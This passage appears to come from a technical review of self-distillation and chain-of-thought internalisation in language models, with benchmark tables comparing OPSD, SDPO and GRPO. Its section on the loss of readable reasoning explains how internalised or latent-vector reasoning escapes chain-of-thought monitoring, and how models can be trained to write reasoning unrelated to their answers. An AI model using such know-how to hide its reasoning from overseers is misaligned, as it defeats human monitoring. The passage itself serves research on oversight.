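The students trained without a hidden rationale show how much of the improvement comes from something other than absorbing one. Their teacher had no rationale in its prompt, so it could teach them only to behave in direct-response mode as the model does in thinking mode. They learned to do this on graph colouring, where they scored 92.3% with answers of 6,369 tokens, close to the teacher's 91.9% and 6,185 tokens. In a sample answer that Kalwar and colleagues print, the student even writes the marker that opens a thinking block.

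This gives a rough way to divide up the gains of the student with 70% hidden:

| Test set | Total gain over the untrained student | Gain with nothing hidden | Further gain from hiding 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs like the training set | 68.3 | 63.1 | 5.2 |
| Harder graphs, even | 65.8 | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| Harder graphs, hubs | 69.9 | 47.3 | 22.6 |

On familiar graphs, more than 90% of the gain comes from the change of mode. On the harder graphs, hiding the rationale accounts for between a third and a half of the gain and greatly reduces the number of tokens used. On GSM8K, hiding the rationale does not improve accuracy. The student with nothing hidden was the most accurate of the five, and it wrote less than any student with part of the rationale hidden. Kalwar and colleagues suggest that reverse KL led this student to settle on one of the teacher's shorter styles of reasoning.

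Tests on the task a model hadn't trained on support the same conclusion. The 4-billion-parameter student that trained on graph colouring with nothing hidden rose from 86.1% to 92.6% on GSM8K. An 8-billion-parameter student that trained on GSM8K with 30% hidden rose from 33% to 87% on graph colouring, writing about 4,600 tokens per graph. School mathematics problems don't teach a model to colour graphs, so this student must have started using an ability it already had in thinking mode.

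Other researchers have seen the same change in training with reference solutions. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in direct-response mode with a thinking-mode teacher that saw only the problem. The model's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 19.3% to 44.6%. With a teacher in direct-response mode, no student exceeded 20.4%. Across four model sizes, thinking-mode teachers made the students' answers 2.7 to 5.8 times longer. In some settings, up to 70% of the answers contained a marker closing the thinking block, even though the prompt had already closed it. Qiu and Agarwal likewise found that teachers without a solution raised direct-response accuracy on new problems by 16 to 23 points, compared with 6 to 11 points for teachers with one.

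A model can start writing out its reasoning even without imitating a thinking-mode teacher. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in direct-response mode did this when trained with an objective the paper calls "repulsive" self-distillation. Its accuracy rose sharply and later collapsed.

The two modes were never fully separate. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that, before further training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 problems in direct-response mode and used phrases such as "wait" in an answer meant to contain no thinking. A student that starts from this mode needs little further training to reason at length.

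Kalwar and colleagues take the improvement from hiding part of the rationale as a sign that the student carries out the hidden part internally. To support this, they had another model judge whether the students' reasoning seemed to start in the middle. It found an abrupt start in 94% to 100% of answers from students with 30% to 70% of the rationale hidden, but in none from the teacher or the student with nothing hidden.

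The students would start abruptly even if they hadn't worked out the earlier steps, because the teacher's prompt ended in the middle of a rationale and they were trained to copy what came next. In the printed samples, the students with 30% and 50% hidden open with a confused fragment, then go back to the first point of the graph and colour it again in writing. The student with 70% hidden looks more like it has internalised the reasoning, since it opens by listing colours for most of the points and then checks them. But we can't tell from one answer whether it computed those colours internally or guessed them and repaired the guess while checking. It would help to count how often the colours in the opening lines already form a valid partial colouring.

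A developer who wants to measure internalisation can also choose a set-up in which a change of mode can't help. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) uses base models as students for this reason, since they haven't had the training that gave the finished models their two modes. It also mentions keeping both teacher and student in thinking mode, so that the training signal would come entirely from the hidden text, though this takes more compute because the answers are longer. The simplest safeguard for a claim that the model no longer needs written steps at all is to limit its output to the final answer, as in the four-token verdicts of the Branch-Solve-Merge student.

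## What the weights compute once the written steps are gone

When a student can write only the final answer, its layers have to do all the computation that the teacher spread over a rationale. On some tasks, a network can rearrange this computation to fit into a few layers. The rearranged computation may give correct answers for every input, or only for inputs like those in training.

### Why written steps add computation

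Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. At each position, a layer uses attention to combine the previous layer's output at that position with its outputs at earlier positions. Within one pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of its input. A rationale of 1,000 tokens therefore gives the model 1,000 more passes, each able to build on the last.

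*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. The paper breaks the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and counts how many must happen one after another. With $L$ layers, internal vectors of $D$ numbers and $T$ tokens of text, this count grows in proportion to $L(\log T+\log D)$. The logarithms appear because adding $T$ numbers in pairs takes only about $\log_2 T$ rounds. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the count is at most 11,662 at the maximum text length, and halving that length would lower it by only 20. A longer prompt lets the model do far more computation in parallel but hardly lengthens the chain.

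Theorists have used similar measures to find limits on what a transformer can do in one pass. According to a summary by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can be reproduced by a circuit whose depth is constant or grows only with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit that shallow can solve certain problems that a step-by-step program solves efficiently, such as planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. But these results describe inputs that grow without limit, so they don't settle whether a particular model can add 8-digit numbers in one pass.

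Addition needs very few rounds of computation, even though we work out the carries one at a time by hand. Each column's two digits determine whether it produces a carry, blocks one, or passes on whatever it receives, so a network could classify all the columns at once and then repeatedly combine neighbouring columns in pairs. In 36,482,915 + 23,517,087, the units column produces a carry and the next six columns pass it on. Combining these seven columns in pairs gives the carry into the leading digit after three rounds instead of seven steps. The method is exact for every sum, but its intermediate results differ from those in a written solution.

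### Removing the steps gradually

Yu and colleagues removed the whole rationale at once and got no improvement on GSM8K. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed it a few tokens at a time. They first trained a model to write the steps $z_1,\dots,z_m$ before the answer $y$, then deleted tokens from the start of the rationale and kept training on the rest. Once $s$ tokens are gone, the loss is

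$$-\log P_\theta(z_{s+1},\dots,z_m,\,y\mid x).$$

The model is trained on the correct steps and answers as ordinary text, without a prompted teacher or a KL divergence to a teacher's predictions. The results therefore bear on what a network can internalise, but not on the choice between forward and reverse KL.

For 12 × 34, the model at first writes 48 + 360 and then 408. At each later stage of training, it has to do only a little more of the calculation without writing it down, and by the last stage it writes 408 immediately. With this method, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) multiplied two 9-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time and answered 11 times as fast as a model that wrote the steps. Training on answers alone gave 29% accuracy on 4-digit numbers and 0% on 9-digit ones.

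Accuracy on 7-digit numbers was lower when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8, or when they removed tokens from the end of the rationale. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier method, which trained a network to predict the vectors inside a teacher that was writing out its steps. That method reached 10% accuracy on 5-digit numbers, compared with 95% for gradual removal.

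On GSM8K the results were more mixed. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Removing the written steps gradually recovered between 7% and 61% of the gain from using them, and model size doesn't explain this variation. The training set had 378,000 problems, about 50 times as many as Yu and colleagues used, so the gradual schedule alone can't explain why these results differ from their failure.

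Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer network that had learned to multiply 4-digit numbers in this way. It got every answer right, while networks trained directly got less than 1% right, even with 12 layers. In the first layer, each attention head picked out one digit from each number and stored information about their product at some position in the text. The second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on units times hundreds, tens times tens and hundreds times units, plus any carry from the lower digits. The written steps had been organised differently, going through the multiplication row by row with running totals.

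The written steps taught the network which digits to combine, but the network did not keep the order of the steps. Bai and colleagues also got perfect accuracy without any written steps, by training the network to predict the running sum behind each digit as a second target. Written steps are therefore not the only way to show a network which intermediate quantities matter.

### Counting without the steps

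Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) chose a simpler task in *Learning through Internalization* so that they could compare many training runs. A modular counter of order $n$ holds a number from 0 to $n-1$. It adds each new input and keeps the remainder after division by $n$. If a counter of order 5 starts at 0 and receives 3, 4, 1 and 2, it passes through the states 3, 2, 3 and 0. The network sees all the inputs and has to give the final state.

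The researchers used sequences of 15, 20 and 25 inputs and three kinds of training: on the final state alone, on every intermediate state, and on every state at first with states gradually removed from the left. They trained four-layer networks on each combination with 30 random seeds. A run counted as a success if its accuracy exceeded 95%, and most runs either did very well or no better than guessing. Memorisation can't explain the successes on long sequences, because a counter of order 3 with 25 inputs has about 850 billion possible sequences and each run used 6.4 million.

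Training on every state succeeded, both on new sequences like those in training and on out-of-distribution sequences with larger inputs, while training on the final state alone failed. Removing the states gradually often worked for sequences like those in training (in about a third of runs in one comparison of counters of order 3, 5 and 7), but far fewer of these networks passed the out-of-distribution test. In two runs plotted in the paper, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as more states were removed.

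The size of the totals may explain this. With a counter of order 5, the 25 inputs in a training sequence add up to 50 on average, and a total of 80 or more occurs roughly once in 100,000 sequences. In the out-of-distribution test, the average total is 80. A network that adds all the inputs first must therefore find the remainder of a number that rarely occurred in training, while one that writes each state never handles a sum above 4 + 4 = 8. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the network has to apply the remainder operation to many inputs at once and may not learn to do so robustly from uniformly drawn sequences.

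When the researchers held the number of parameters fixed, wide networks with four layers internalised the counter more often than narrower ones with 10 or 25. This is evidence against the idea that each removed step moves into its own layer, which would favour deep networks. Even a single layer was sometimes enough, since attention can add all the inputs in one operation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wide networks also had more attention units, and a separate test found that more of these help at a fixed width.

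Counters of prime order were harder to internalise, with orders 11 and 13 succeeding less often than 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can split a counter of composite order into smaller ones. For example, the remainder after dividing by 12 follows from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. They prove that a network with about $\log T$ layers can count this way over $T$ inputs, with a width proportional to the sum of the prime powers in the factorisation of the order $n$. That sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for order 12 but 11 for order 11. Order 16 fits this explanation less well, because it is a single prime power and its sum is 16. However, the theorem gives only a sufficient width, so a narrower network may also work.

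In one variation, the network could still write out its steps. The researchers trained it on a mix of rationales of many lengths, with a token in the input that set the length. It learned to answer directly, but it did better on out-of-distribution sequences when the token was set to make it write out every state. The network trained by gradual removal could not recover performance this way.

### A case where removal provably works

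Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradual removal can lead to an exact solution. In their task, the input is $d$ random bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at $k$ fixed but unknown positions, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the positions are the first, third and fourth of five, and the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The bits at those positions are 1, 1 and 1. The written steps are the parities of the first one, two and three of these bits, which are 1, 0 and 1. Finding the positions from inputs and final answers alone is provably hard for algorithms that use only averages over the data, and theorists often use such algorithms to model gradient training.

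The theorem concerns a transformer with one layer in which most parts are fixed. Its attention lacks the usual normalisation (the softmax) and depends only on position, so its prediction at position $i$ is

$$f_W(a)_i=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\le i}W_{ij}\,a_j\Big),$$

where $a_j$ are the bits and written steps so far, $W$ holds the weights to learn, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that equals 0 at every even whole number and 1 at every odd one.

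In the first phase, the network learns to write all the steps, and the weights behind its first prediction select the first bit in the set. Training then removes the first step, so the network has to predict the second parity directly from the input, which requires adding only one more bit to its sum. After $k$ phases, the sum contains exactly the bits in the set, each with a weight of −1. In the example, the sum is −3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. With high probability, the final network is right for every possible input. The proof requires a number of examples per phase that grows roughly as $d^3$, and it relies on rounding the weights to whole numbers after each phase. In an experiment with 20 bits, 9 of them in the set, training worked without rounding.

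This is consistent with the losses on counters, even though a counter of order 2 also computes a parity. The theorem gives the network $\sigma$, which already separates odd from even for every whole number, so the network only has to find the set. In the experiments, the networks also had to learn the remainder function from examples, and their learned version could be wrong on unfamiliar totals. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this the main source of the mismatch.

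### Compressed copies and shortcuts

The parity network is a faithful compressed copy of its written steps because it gives the same final answer on every input, even if it doesn't compute the intermediate parities. A shortcut agrees with the steps on most training inputs but relies on some regularity that other inputs lack. (Some researchers also call any solution with fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is exact.) A test can distinguish this kind of shortcut from a compressed copy only if it includes problems on which they would give different answers.

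Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, built such a test from short chains of arithmetic. In one example, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, and the model must give c without writing anything else. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on problems of one to five steps. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, it solved every new problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

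Unlike the counters and the multiplication network, which mostly worked in parallel, this network worked step by step. The researchers ran it on two versions of a problem, copied internal vectors from one run into the other, and observed which copies changed the answer. They found that each intermediate result appeared at the end of its equation, and higher layers then used it for the next equation.

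The model trained on equations in random order learned a shortcut and solved only about 40% of five-step problems. In the example above, the shortcut is to skip b and compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the minus sign then applies to every number that makes up a. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the same model scored 92% when no variable followed a minus sign, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The scores of the model trained on ordered equations varied only slightly.

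The large models of 2024 had the same weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from almost 100% to about 30% as more variables followed minus signs. It did better on nine-step problems with no such variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of what a model can do internally.

### How much current models do without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model can discover from final answers alone. In their task, several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model is given the far end of one branch and has to name the point on that branch next to the centre, which requires tracing the branch back. The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and checked whether its accuracy was detectably above chance. A small transformer managed three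 steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in its prompt, reached seven.

Models trained on five steps could then handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing. When models could write out the tracing, they learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps internally from a mixture of short and long problems. The limit therefore applies more to finding a procedure than to carrying it out. The training set for Lin and colleagues' model included problems of every length from one step to five, which may also explain why that model learned from final answers and the counter networks did not. A student that trains on a teacher's final answers to long problems has no short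 problems to learn from, which is a reason to include some or to remove the written steps gradually.

Models have been getting better at answering ordinary math problems immediately. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a 50% chance of solving a problem without written reasoning if it takes a typical competition entrant 3.5 minutes. This problem length had been doubling about every nine months. The human times were the model's own estimates, and if they were all off by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes would change but the doubling time would not.

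*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it answered immediately, and 51% when meaningless text such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. The filler's words are fixed in advance, so they can't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, which evidently helps, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps the model can compute.

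### Replacing text with vectors

Some methods keep the intermediate steps without writing them out in words. In Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input instead of writing a token, so the top layer's output can again reach the bottom layer. CODI, a later method, adds self-distillation by training the model's internal vectors to match those it has when it writes the steps in text.

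Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, compared several of these methods on GPT-2 Small. The table gives percentages of GSM8K problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 512 attempts:

| Method | Tokens or vectors of reasoning | One attempt | Any of 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | About 27 | 47.5 | 89.5 |
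| Coconut | 6 | 32.5 | 59.7 |
| CODI | 6 | 37.9 | 76.3 |
| LOTUS | 78 | 49.6 | 75.2 |
| Kim, Cho and colleagues' method | 6 | 40.5 | 78.6 |

Only LOTUS matched written steps on a single attempt, and it used more positions than the written steps did. All the vector methods fell behind over many attempts. Coconut, CODI and LOTUS produce one fixed set of vectors per problem, so repeated attempts vary only in how the model turns those vectors into an answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues instead trained their model on several correct rationales for each problem, and it generates a different set of vectors each time. On the harder MATH-500 problems, their model solved 43.4% over 512 attempts, compared with 43.5% for written steps, but only 1.5% in one attempt, compared with 2.8% for written steps. These results come from a very small model, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare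 in a large one.

### The loss of readable reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer, and they use other models to monitor it automatically. Neither is possible once the reasoning is internalised. In the Branch-Solve-Merge experiment, a reader of the teacher's written criteria could notice if it rewarded length, but the student outputs only a four-token verdict, which gives no sign of how it was reached. Kalwar and colleagues hid only the opening of the rationale, which left the rest readable and gave better results on harder graphs.

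Distillation doesn't increase how much serial computation a model can hide, because the number of layers stays the same. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the depth measure that ordinary distillation leaves unchanged for this reason. Distillation can change how much of the available depth a model uses. Feeding vectors back into the model raises the limit, since each vector adds another full pass without readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that six such passes would give the smallest Gemma 3 model more than twice the hidden depth of the largest. Redwood Research also notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. The cause is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being part of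 it.

A model may also keep writing text that no longer contains its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, produced this deliberately by training a model to write reasoning about an unrelated task before each correct answer. To detect such cases, they compare the probability of the model's answer after its rationale, $p_1$, with its probability without one, $p_0$:

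$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p_1-\log p_0}{-(\log p_1+\log p_0)}.$$

A second score measures the effect of replacing the rationale with an irrelevant one of the same length instead of removing it. A score near zero means that the answer hardly depends on the text. High scores are harder to interpret without also looking at the two probabilities. If the rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the necessity score is 0.96, but if it raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.999, the score is 0.98, even though the answer was already likely without the rationale.

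Neither score applies to a student that writes only its answer. A developer can still ask the teacher to write out its reasoning on the same question, but that reasoning explains the teacher's answer, and the student may have reached the same answer by a shortcut.

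## Training on worked solutions and the effect on unseen problems

A model can also learn from worked solutions while still writing out its reasoning. The student attempts a problem, and a teacher that sees the solution or feedback on the attempt provides a target for every token. Reinforcement learning often provides only one number per attempt, for right or wrong, so the teacher's signal could carry much more information. However, a style of reasoning that suits a teacher with the solution in its prompt may not suit a student that has to find the solution itself.

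### Two methods and their reported gains

Zhao and colleagues introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. For each problem, the student writes one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens in direct-response mode. A frozen teacher in thinking mode, with the reference solution in its prompt, then scores the attempt using a clipped forward KL. The procedure doesn't check whether the attempt is correct.

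They compared OPSD with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. If GRPO's sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from them. With the smallest model, this happened in more than half of the GRPO batches within 100 steps. The figures below are average accuracies on three mathematics competitions, with the trained models in thinking mode.

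| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD's lead over GRPO is large only for the smallest model. For the other two, OPSD's best result is less than a point above GRPO's best, and OPSD's final version scores below GRPO's best. The reduction in compute is more impressive, because GRPO generated eight answers per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each, a total of about 125 times OPSD's limit.

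Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, needs no reference solutions. The student attempts each problem several times, and the teacher's prompt contains a successful attempt, if there is one, or feedback such as an error message. In one example, the student writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that the list should leave out n. The teacher's probabilities then differ from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range. SDPO's default loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that compares each model with a mixture of the two.

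On science questions and a test of choosing software tools, two models averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, the set of 131 programming problems used in the comparison of teachers, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. After 60 steps, students reached 48.3% when the teacher had both the environment's output and successful attempts, 42.6% when it had only successful attempts, and 39.9% when it had only the environment's output.

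On average, SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues concluded that much of the longer reasoning was superficial.

### The claim that self-distillation forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues instead argue that a model can use the method to learn one skill after another without losing the earlier ones. Their teacher is given an expert's worked example for each question, and the student trains on its own text. They argue that matching such a teacher requires only a small change to the model. On the tool-choosing task, the teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the initial model's, while a model fine-tuned directly on the examples ended up 1.26 nats away. Training the student on text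 written by the same teacher gave lower accuracy on the new task than training it on its own text, so the teacher's quality doesn't fully explain the gains.

Direct fine-tuning can damage a model that reasons at length. In one medical experiment, the training data contained answers but no long reasoning. Fine-tuning directly on this data lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation from the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%, with answers of 4,180 tokens.

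However, fine-tuning on someone else's text is a weak baseline for forgetting. Reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison because it also trains on the model's own text. Hübotter and colleagues tested their programming models on instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. The average score fell from 43.5 before training to 42.4 with SDPO and 41.8 with GRPO, so SDPO had only a slight advantage.

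*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) finds the opposite when training continues over a series of tasks, where SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. The paper links this to larger changes in the model's weights and answers, and to a loop in which teacher and student reinforce each other's quirks. It concludes that training on the student's own text isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and that self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and reliable.

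### Losing the words of doubt

Short, confident answers are an improvement only if the model didn't need the hesitation. Kim and colleagues tested this in mathematics. They counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", in answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model answered 100 fairly hard problems with different contexts in its prompt:

| Context | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
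|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including its long reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The full solution cut words of doubt by a factor of about 21, mostly because the answers were a seventh as long, but the words also became a third as frequent per token. The write-up had little effect on style, even though it raised accuracy by 48 points. This may be why the answers from Shenfeld and colleagues' medical model kept most of their length, since its teacher's examples, like the write-up, didn't contain long reasoning.

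Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers written with no solution in the prompt or 800 written with the full solution in the prompt.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without a solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the full solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

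Correctness was clearly not enough to make the answers good training data. The answers written with access to the solution skip the search for a method, because the model that wrote them didn't need to search. A student trained to imitate them learns to commit to an approach before it has reason to. The two sets of answers also differ greatly in length, so this experiment can't separate the effect of removing expressions of doubt from the effect of removing working in general.

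Scores also fell in on-policy training with SDPO and a frozen teacher. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions lowered it by about 41%. The loss was about 12% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode and 46% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Giving the teacher only the write-up reduced the loss for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but they still ended below their starting scores. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, but lowering it to match only delayed the decline.

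In one of the problems with printed answers, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999, and the three columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The SDPO model found that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8, but it applied only the first condition. It counted ten options per column and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The GRPO model also applied the second condition, checked several examples, and reached the correct answer of 45.

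### Does the missing doubt cause the damage?

Kim and colleagues give two further pieces of evidence that it does. First, the teacher's predictions differed most from the student's on these words. The divergence averaged 0.076 over common tokens, but was 0.516 for one form of "Hmm" and nearly twice the average for the most frequent form of "Wait". Part of this may be due to position, since many of these words open a sentence, where there are more choices for the next word.

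Their second test removed the teacher. During GRPO training, they gave every word that expressed doubt a credit of −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations. Being sure that doubt is what matters would also require a run that penalises equally common words that don't express doubt, because penalising parts of correct answers could itself be harmful.

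SDPO also lowered the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter model's next-token distribution from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it slightly to 0.401. The student's predictions became more confident, even though it did not have the solution that justified the teacher's confidence. According to a summary by Adhinarta and colleagues, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) likewise finds that self-distillation suppresses backtracking and shortens answers in models that already reason at length.

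Kim and colleagues explain the link between shorter answers and higher accuracy in chemistry by task coverage, meaning how many kinds of problem the training has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. Their mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems come from separate competitions. A model can leave hesitation out of its answers when the same kinds of question recur, because it has already learned which method to use.

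They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model in direct-response mode on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training scores fell below GRPO's. On unseen competition problems, GRPO's results improved as the training set grew. SDPO reduced the model's accuracy most with the smallest sets, and still reduced it with all 512 problems. When the training problems cover a narrow range, SDPO therefore looks good only if the test problems resemble them.

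### The reused programming problems

The LiveCodeBench result has this weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's test cases, and evaluated on the same problems with all the test cases. A program that passes half the tests usually passes the rest, because they all check the same specification. The evaluation could therefore detect a program written to satisfy particular tests, but it couldn't show whether the model had become better at programming.

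In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta and colleagues used half of the problems for training and the other half for testing. They trained three models with each method for 200 steps, using four random seeds. The table gives the change in the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with held-out tests | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
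| Qwen3 8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Training with SDPO greatly improved performance on the training problems but did not help on unseen ones. Half of this benchmark is only about 65 problems, so the two smaller declines on unseen problems amount to one or two problems at most. But all three models improved on unseen problems when trained with GRPO on the same small set. The SDPO models also produced fewer distinct programs for each training problem, as one would expect if they were memorising solutions.

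The clean split also reproduced the original result. After 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues had stopped, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems. It had learned them faster, but on the two Qwen3 models GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

### Accuracy in other subjects

Adhinarta and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one of the five science and tool-use tasks at a time and tested it on all five. The last two columns give the average change on the four tasks the model hadn't trained on.

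| Training task | Before | SDPO, same task | GRPO, same task | SDPO, other tasks | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO's gains in the sciences came with large losses elsewhere. For example, training on biology lowered accuracy on materials science from 59.0% to 32.6%. The model could answer many of these questions before training, so the drop is forgetting, which is consistent with *Denser ≠ Better*. Hübotter and colleagues found no comparable losses on general benchmarks after training on programs.

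The damage also varied widely between seeds. After training on physics, the tool-use score averaged 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Training on tool use with SDPO left the model worse at tool use itself, although that task looks like an exception in the table. Hübotter and colleagues had reported a gain on the same task, to 68.5%, but they used the highest score reached during five hours of training, while Adhinarta and colleagues used the score at step 200. SDPO's accuracy on some tasks peaked early and then declined, so the choice of checkpoint may explain much of the disagreement. A developer who uses SDPO should test at intervals and on tasks outside the training set.

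### What OPSD transfers

OPSD did not lower accuracy in this way, but Adhinarta and colleagues question whether the solutions produced its gains. Zhao and colleagues' teacher has the solution, which the student does not, and also runs in a different mode.

To separate the two, Adhinarta and colleagues gave the teacher the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. With the 8-billion-parameter model tested in thinking mode, as in the original paper, average accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.0% with the right solution, 65.3% with no solution and 65.1% with the solution to a different problem. The right solution gave the best average in only three of 18 combinations of model and mode, each time by less than a percentage point.

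The teacher's mode mattered far more when the student was tested in direct-response mode. A thinking-mode teacher with no solution in its prompt taught the same model to reason at length and raised its accuracy from 19.3% to 44.6%, while direct-response teachers hardly helped. The thinking-mode teacher raised accuracy only to 33.1% when its prompt included the right solution, and to 33.2% when it included an unrelated one.

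Olmo 3 has no switch between modes, so the researchers used two separate teachers. A student that learned from its own weights gained 3.6 points, and one that learned from the family's thinking model gained 13.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions is a simpler option for a developer who only wants longer reasoning in direct-response mode. It brought the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 50.0%, above every version of OPSD. The fine-tuning set contains long reasoning, so it too can teach the student to reason at length.

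Kim and colleagues also tried OPSD on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the thinking-mode teacher, the model improved at first, but the gains shrank as training continued. With both teacher and student in thinking mode, accuracy, answer length and the number of words expressing doubt all fell throughout training.

### When would copying the teacher raise the reward?

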